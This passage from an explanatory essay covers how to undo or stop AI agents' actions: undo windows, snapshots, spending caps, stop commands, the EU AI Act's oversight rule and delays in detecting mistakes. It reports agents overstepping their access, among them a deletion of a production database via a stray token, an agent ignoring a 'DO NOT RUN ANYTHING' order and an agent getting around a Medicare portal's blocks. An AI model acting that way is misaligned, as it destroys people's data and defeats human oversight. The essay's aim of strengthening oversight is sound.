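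An undo function can also fail when someone needs it. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026) describes how a team deleted the wrong volume on Railway and reattached it within the grace period. Railway's software listed the volume as ready, but it still had a deletion date and the team could not read the files. The volume held only development data. Users can avoid discovering such a failure with more important data by practising a restoration before they let an agent delete anything.

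Reversible deletion protects only the object it covers. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer had erased the tables inside a database. A grace period for deleted volumes didn't help because the volume still existed. Someone replied on the forum that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made backups. The customer pointed out that Railway had recovered PocketOS's data from its off-site copies.

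A snapshot, a copy of everything at one moment, covers that case. Its cost is the good work that a restoration throws away. If the user takes a snapshot every T hours and a mistake is equally likely at any time, restoring the last clean copy loses on average

T/2 + L hours of work

where L is the feedback latency. With nightly snapshots and a mistake that the user corrects after three days, that is three and a half days of other changes to redo or merge. More frequent snapshots shrink only the first term. Old snapshots also have to last long enough. If the user keeps seven nightly copies and notices a corrupted address list after eight days, every copy contains the corruption. The agent must also have no power over the copies, which is why Crane objects so strongly to storing backups on the volume they are meant to protect.

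Working in an isolated copy protects the original only if the agent's credentials are also limited to the copy. The agent at PocketOS was working in a staging environment, but a token in a file gave it access outside that environment. A copy also goes out of date. If an agent spends a day reorganising a copy of a customer list while staff keep editing the original, someone has to merge the two versions afterwards.

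Some actions have no useful undo window, and there a limit on amount or speed can at least cap the loss. For payments, the largest possible loss before a correction is

limit per payment × payments allowed per hour × latency in hours

With limits of $50 per payment and four payments an hour, the user can lose $2,400 during a 12-hour feedback delay. A daily limit of $200 greatly reduces this loss, but if it resets at midnight, an agent that goes wrong in the evening can still spend $400 by morning. These limits also delay the user's own urgent purchases, and they don't prevent a single destructive act. A limit of one deletion an hour would have let the agent at PocketOS delete the database.

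### Effects that nobody can take back

None of these methods can reverse a disclosure, because deleting the original message or file doesn't erase what the recipient remembers or has copied.

A user can sometimes limit the harm from a leak by making the leaked information useless. Changing a leaked password quickly, for example, still prevents most of the harm, but a medical history can't be changed. When planning for leaks, it helps to consider whether the user could make a secret useless within the time a correction takes.

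Undoing an agent's action can't recover lost time, so it is no use to people whose deadline has already passed. Railway returned PocketOS's data on Monday, but the rental customers had come for their cars on Saturday. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* covers a case in which an agent with access to a production server reportedly erased months of editing. A studio can edit a season again, but it may not finish before the broadcast date.

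### What a stop command needs

Undoing an agent's action is much harder while the agent is still working, because it may repeat the action or build on it. The user therefore has to be able to stop the agent first.

A stop command must work even if the agent ignores instructions. Crane describes a December 2025 incident in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the order and then ran more commands. Yue also found that a model may not follow a stop message sent in the chat. The user can instead end the agent's processes from the operating system, which does not depend on the model following instructions. Revoking the agent's access tokens at the service it is using also works when the user cannot reach the computer it runs on.

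The stop command also has to reach everything the agent has started. If the agent is running a script that deletes old files, stopping only the agent leaves the script running. The agent may also have scheduled a job for midnight, handed part of the work to other agents or sent a request that a distant server has accepted. Cancelling an access token blocks new requests to that service but may not stop one already under way. A good stop function records each of these activities as the agent starts it, because a user in a hurry will not think of them all.

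Speed matters most when a user needs to stop an agent. A developer reportedly lost 48,000 files to Claude Code within 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*. At a steady pace, that is about 466 files a second. A stop that took effect after 30 seconds would have saved roughly 34,000 files, but after 5.5 minutes there would have been none left to save.

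Finally, the agent needs a safe state to stop in. An agent that halts halfway through moving a database to a new server may leave some orders on the old server, some on the new one, and some on both. Database software has long dealt with this by grouping changes into transactions, which take effect completely or not at all. An agent cannot group emails and flight bookings this way, because it does not control the recipients or the airline. It can still log each completed step so that the user knows what there is to undo.

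People stop an agent sooner if stopping it costs little. Suppose a mistake would cost $500 if the agent continued, and stopping the agent would destroy $20 of unfinished work. Stopping is worthwhile once the user thinks the chance of a mistake is above 4 percent. If the agent can pause and resume at a cost of $1, the threshold falls to 0.2 percent, so the user can pause it on a vague suspicion and work out what is happening afterwards. The agent then takes no actions while the user is understanding the problem and deciding what to do, which took two of the 5.5 minutes in the photo example. Pausing also preserves the agent's record of what it was doing, some of which may be lost if the user kills the process.

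### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output, as well as stop the system with the button mentioned earlier.

The article does not specify how quickly a provider's system must halt or how long a decision must remain reversible. A regulator could still argue that a stop button that works only after the damage is done does not allow effective oversight.

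Most personal agents may fall outside the duty, which applies to high-risk AI systems. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, a system counts as high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that tidies a mailbox or maintains a small company's database does not obviously qualify. The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

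### Mistakes that nobody notices

No one can undo an action until they notice that it needs undoing. Crane noticed within minutes, but an action that breaks nothing can stay hidden for months, even from a company with far more staff and better records than any single user has.

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent found a way around the portal's blocks. The agent reached public and non-public files, though he said there was no evidence that it had accessed anyone's personal Medicare details.

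Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) collects the later dates from the company, the government and press reports.

| Date | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the activity in a review of earlier training and evaluation | About 58 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible | 84 |
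| 11 September | Someone at the agency reads the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency informs Australia's signals intelligence service | 89 |
| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details | 96 |

OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice what the agent had done, and nearly four more to tell the people affected, because it wanted to finish its investigation first. It has said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A 48-hour undo window would have closed about eight weeks before OpenAI noticed, and a 30-day window about four weeks before. Neither would have helped with the files the agent had read, but the agent could just as easily have altered or deleted something without anyone noticing.

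OpenAI was quicker to trace the attack on Hugging Face, which took place from 11 to 13 July. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after it began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI was probably quicker in large part because Hugging Face had raised the alarm, since it found the Medicare access only because the Hugging Face attack prompted it to review older activity.

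These delays do not apply directly to one person with one agent. OpenAI was overseeing a very large number of runs, and a single user has much less to search. But that user has no security team and may never think to look. If the agent sends a confidential file to the wrong supplier, the user may only find out when the supplier mentions it.

A longer undo window and quicker detection work best together. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes, and the user notices 90 of them within hours. The other 10 are silent, and the time until the user notices them is exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 days. With a 48-hour undo window, about 9 of the 100 become permanent. Extending the window to 30 days reduces this to about 4, and also halving the mean detection time for silent mistakes reduces it to about 1. Halving the detection time with the 48-hour window still leaves about 9, because most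 silent mistakes still go unnoticed for more than two days.

An undo window is more useful if the software reminds the user before it closes. A message each evening could list the deletions that will become final the next day and the payments about to go out. The user then has to check a short list at a known time instead of watching for trouble all day. The list can include only actions that the software has recorded and can still reverse, so it would not have revealed the visit to the Medicare portal.
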